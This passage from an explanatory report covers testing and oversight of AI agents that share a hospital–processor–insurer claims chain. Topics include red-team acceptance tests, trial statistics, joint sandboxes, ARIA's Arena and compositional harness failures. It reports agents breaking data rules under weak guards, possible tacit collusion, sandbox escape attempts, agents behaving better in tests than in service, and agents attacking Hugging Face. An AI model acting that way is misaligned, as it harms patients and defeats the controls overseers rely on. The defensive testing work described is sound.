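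Competition law matters less while the chain has one hospital, one processor and one insurer, since they don't compete. It would matter a great deal if a second insurer joined and each insurer could see from the pooled log how many claims the other received and how quickly it paid them. Tractor makers in the United Kingdom pooled vehicle registration data that revealed each competitor's sales in detail. The European Commission prohibited the exchange in 1992, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 1998, although the makers had not been found to fix prices.

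The operator can reduce this risk by keeping each insurer's records separate, giving members only combined or older figures, and opening detailed records to an independent investigator after an incident. The agreement should also state the grounds for expulsion in advance and let someone outside the group hear the appeal, because two insurers with the power to vote out a third might use a safety rule to remove a competitor.

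## Testing the arrangement before relying on it

The three firms have an agreement, shared controls and records they can combine, but nobody has yet tried to break the whole arrangement. They should try this with invented patient files before any real file passes through it. The agreement should state in advance which test results would stop deployment, because firms that have already paid for a system are tempted to excuse its failures.

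### What to inject and what to measure

An acceptance test has to include attempts to break the rules, because a count of zero violations is no evidence that the gateway works if no agent tried anything forbidden. The testers need a scripted agent that ignores every prompt and keeps trying forbidden actions, alongside the firms' real agents doing ordinary work. They should count blocked attempts separately from violations that took effect.

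| Rule | What the testers inject | What they measure | What stops deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record rule | Restricted files that each contain a unique invented detail, which agents copy, summarise and translate | Details that reach the insurer; approved files that the gateway refuses | Any unapproved copy that gets through, or rewritten passages above an agreed rate |
| Rate rule | Simultaneous calls from all three firms near the limit, lost replies, and a restart of the counter | Calls that the registry answers in the hour | A 301st answered call |
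| Stop rule | A revocation just after the agent renews its credential, with a slow clock and a full queue | Time from the revocation to the last request that anyone acts on | Any time over 60 seconds |
| Filter rule | An altered filter, a disabled filter, an old attestation report, and a report from another machine | Claims that the insurer accepts without valid evidence | One such claim |

The restart is worth testing because a counter that loses its total at half past the hour could allow 300 more calls.

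The testers should also list every path by which an agent could act, such as the claims interface, e-mail, a script, or a comment field in the registry, and then send a harmless but unauthorised item along each one. If the controls block the item on nine paths out of ten, coverage is 90 per cent, even if those nine carry 99.9 per cent of normal traffic. A hostile agent needs only one open path, so deployment should stop if an agent could use any open path to break a rule.

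Next, the testers switch off each shared component in turn and record whether agents wait, stop or carry on unchecked. The arrangement fails the test if, during an outage, a restricted file gets past the point where the gateway sits, or if a queued request goes through afterwards without a new check for revocation.

A gateway that refuses everything would pass all of these tests. The firms therefore need a limit on how many legitimate actions it refuses, perhaps 1 in 200 approved files, and should record whether the agent still finishes the job after a refusal. If refusals are too common, staff will look for ways round the gateway.

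### How many clean trials a claim needs

If the true violation rate is p, the probability of seeing no violation in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that a clean test leaves plausible at 95 per cent confidence:

p ≈ 3 / n

For the 384 clean trials in POLIS, the result is 3 / 384, or about 0.8 per cent. Abdullah X's figure of nearly 1 per cent comes from the Wilson interval, a slightly more cautious formula.

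Suppose the claims chain handles 200 claims an hour around the clock, and one in ten comes from a restricted file. At a violation rate of 0.8 per cent, nearly four restricted files a day would reach the insurer improperly. At 1 in 10,000, this would happen about once every three weeks. The firms need about 30,000 trials without a violation before they can say the rate is below that. If one violation occurs, they need about 47,000 trials in total. If they change the system in response, they have to restart the count.

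Running so many trials can be cheap. All 5,280 episodes in POLIS cost $3.02 in model fees, so 30,000 similar ones would cost about $17. A realistic claim takes many more steps, but even at a hundred times the price, the fees would be modest compared with the damage a leak could do.

Running a large number of tests matters most for the parts of the system that vary between runs, such as an agent or a filter built on a language model. A program that checks signatures does the same thing every time, so the testers learn more from 50 different kinds of bad signature than from 30,000 copies of one. The stop rule falls between these two cases because delays vary. If 59 test revocations all take effect within 60 seconds, the firms can claim with 95 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent of revocations under those conditions will do so.

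### Trials that repeat one another

The formula assumes that trials are independent, but trials with one model and one set of prompts largely repeat one another. POLIS ran its models at temperature 0, where a model nearly always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Running one scenario 1,000 times at that setting would add almost no information beyond the first run.

Different scenarios can also yield the same finding. Under the weaker guard, which relied on a changeable label, DeepSeek V3.2 broke the rule in all 18 relabelling episodes where the internal route had a lower payoff than the forbidden one, and in none of the six where the payoffs were equal. Those 18 violations are closer to one finding about one model than to 18 separate findings. A tester who had used only Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 Mini would have seen no violations in 48 relabelling episodes under this guard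 and might have approved it.

Statisticians estimate the effective number of trials as

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of trials in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. POLIS has 96 trials for each of four models. If ρ were only 0.1, the 384 trials would be worth about 37, and the plausible violation rate would rise from 0.8 to about 8 per cent. Nobody knows the true correlation, but the example shows how much depends on it.

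The firms should therefore vary the files, tasks and wording, and report results separately for each model. If the processor's agent uses only one of the four models, only 96 clean trials are relevant, which at best support a claim that its violation rate is below about 3 per cent. Wording can also change the result. When Abdullah X gave agents three equivalent phrasings of each task and no rule, all three phrasings produced the same violation result in only 63.5 per cent of cases.

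A group also enforces a rule less reliably as a whole than each firm does alone. If each of ten participants enforces a rule 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all ten do so only 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90 per cent of the time. For all ten to do so 99 per cent of the time, each would have to reach 99.9 per cent. If they all buy the same filter, their failures may coincide, so there could be fewer occasions when any firm fails, but each could affect every firm at once.

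### Partners that nobody can copy

Each firm can run these tests on its own agents, but the rules apply to the whole chain. The hospital can't build a faithful copy of the processor's agent because it doesn't know the agent's model, prompts, tools or memory, and the processor may not want to reveal them. Reid and colleagues call this the joint evaluation gap.

The hospital can instead simulate a range of plausible partners, possibly including further copies of its own agent. It can do this alone, before it knows who its partners will be. Simulated partners are good enough for testing a control that treats every sender alike. For example, the registry should refuse the 301st call whether it comes from the processor's agent or a ten-line script.

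Simulation is much weaker for behaviour that depends on the partner. For example, a simulated processor built by the hospital will probably share the hospital's vocabulary and so hide a mismatch in how the two firms mark restricted files. Reid and colleagues point out that failures such as tacit collusion arise only when the parties have truly different goals. A simulation can show that an agent is capable of something harmful, but it is less reliable for estimating how often the agent would do it with real partners.

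Reid and colleagues therefore recommend that agreements require joint tests in a shared sandbox, with the instruments and results open to every participant. For the claims chain, the sandbox would contain a copy of the gateway and registry, invented patients, and the three firms' actual agents. The processor could still bring a better-behaved agent to the test than the one it uses in service. Attestation can help, because the partners can require the same software measurement in the test and in service.

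### Shared test environments in late 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is paying for a public environment of this kind, the Scaling Trust Arena, as part of a programme worth nearly £50 million. According to ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, the Arena will be a physical space where agents run small organisations that trade, make payments and operate machines. Some teams will compete to run successful organisations, while others will earn rewards for exposing weaknesses.

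The Arena isn't open yet. ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026), issued in March, set aside an initial £10 million and planned an October launch, but the opening has moved to early 2027. ARIA is now building the Arena with Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design and has published an initial specification.

The three firms could already use ARIA's proposed scoring in their own sandbox. ARIA wants to plot usefulness and security separately, because an agent that never communicates leaks nothing but is also useless. Attacking teams would score only by making other agents break their security policies.

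The Arena itself will suit them less well. Anyone in the world may enter, and ARIA intends to release the results, including transcripts, so it is better for testing a general method than a private claims system. ARIA's request also lists related projects, such as Vending-Bench Arena, where agents deal with one another in a shared economy, and the Concordia Contest, which covers cooperation with familiar and unfamiliar agents. These also test agents in set tasks rather than a particular group of firms with its own gateway and contract.

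Any shared environment needs its own protection. ARIA expects attempts to break out of the sandbox, steal other teams' strategies and overload the system. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were being tested at the time, so the firms' sandbox should have no route to live systems.

### Safe changes that fail together

A system that passes its acceptance test will soon change. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) measured what can happen when each change is safe by itself. The paper uses "harness" to mean everything around the model that can be updated, including its memory, prompts, skills and tools. In its example, a prompt update adds Bob to a group that may use the stored bank accounts, and a memory update stores a new account. Either update is harmless alone, but together they give Bob access to the new account.

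The researchers tested without attackers, running each task with neither change, with each change separately, and with both. They counted a failure only if the agent was safe in the first three runs, could still do the task with each separate change, and was unsafe with both. They found 43 such failures, in 22 of 157 eligible tests on the AgentDojo benchmark, 2 of 11 on Agent-SafetyBench, and 19 of 1,243 on Agent Security Bench. In another 18 cases, every single change and every pair was safe, but combining three changes caused a failure.

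The rates, from 1.5 to 18 per cent, shouldn't be applied to other systems. All the agents ran on one model, Qwen3-32B, and the AgentDojo tests used 60 variants of a single refund request, so the tests are far from independent. Zhang and colleagues say they did not set out to estimate how common these failures are in practice. The study does establish that approving changes one at a time can miss such failures.

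They also compared ways of catching the failures.

| Method | Failures left, out of 43 | Added time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Check every action while the agent runs | 1 | 81–140 seconds |
| Retest the whole harness after a change (SHE) | 12 | 77–138 seconds |
| Retest only changes likely to affect behaviour (HarnessLens) | 14 | 17–34 seconds |
| Check actions that combine changes known or predicted to interact (the study's monitor) | 3 | 20–33 seconds |

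Retesting everything still left more than a quarter of the failures, because a test reveals only the combinations that its tasks activate. The monitor's result is probably optimistic because the monitor judged actions by the benchmarks' own safety criteria, which a live system would not have.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. If an agent has ten memory entries, ten prompts and ten tools, one new tool creates 11 × 11 − 1 = 120 new combinations, counting those with one existing memory entry, one existing prompt, or one of each. In the claims chain, the parts of a combination may also belong to different firms. The hospital's agent might start attaching a short clinical note to each file, while the processor adds a tool that copies notes into claims. Each firm's own tests would pass, but the insurer would still receive restricted text.

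### When to test again

The firms should agree which changes require a new test, and each should announce such changes before making them.

| Change | Minimum new test |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | Every trial that depends on the model's behaviour, counted from zero |
| New tool | The list of action paths, then the tool together with existing prompts and memory |
| New participant | A joint test of all four rules, including totals and revocations that involve the new firm |
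| New or altered rule | Tests of that rule, and of legitimate actions refused under all the rules together |

Attestation can enforce part of this schedule if the firms approve each new software measurement only after the joint test. It won't detect changes to a model hosted by an outside provider or to an agent's memory, which changes daily.

An agent's surroundings also change after testing. Reid and colleagues describe a booking agent that was tested against a handful of other agents but competes with dozens six months later. They recommend updating test environments regularly and comparing an agent's behaviour with its own earlier results, which can reveal a change in the agent even when its surroundings have changed too.

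The three firms could do this by sending 100 invented restricted files through the live chain every day. If a change of model raised the violation rate to 5 per cent, the chance of at least one violation in that day's files would be more than 99 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰), provided the files varied enough to count as independent. A rise to 1 per cent would take about three days to detect with 95 per cent probability. The insurer's payment system needs a list of the invented claims so that it doesn't pay them, but the processor's agent mustn't be able to tell them from real ones.
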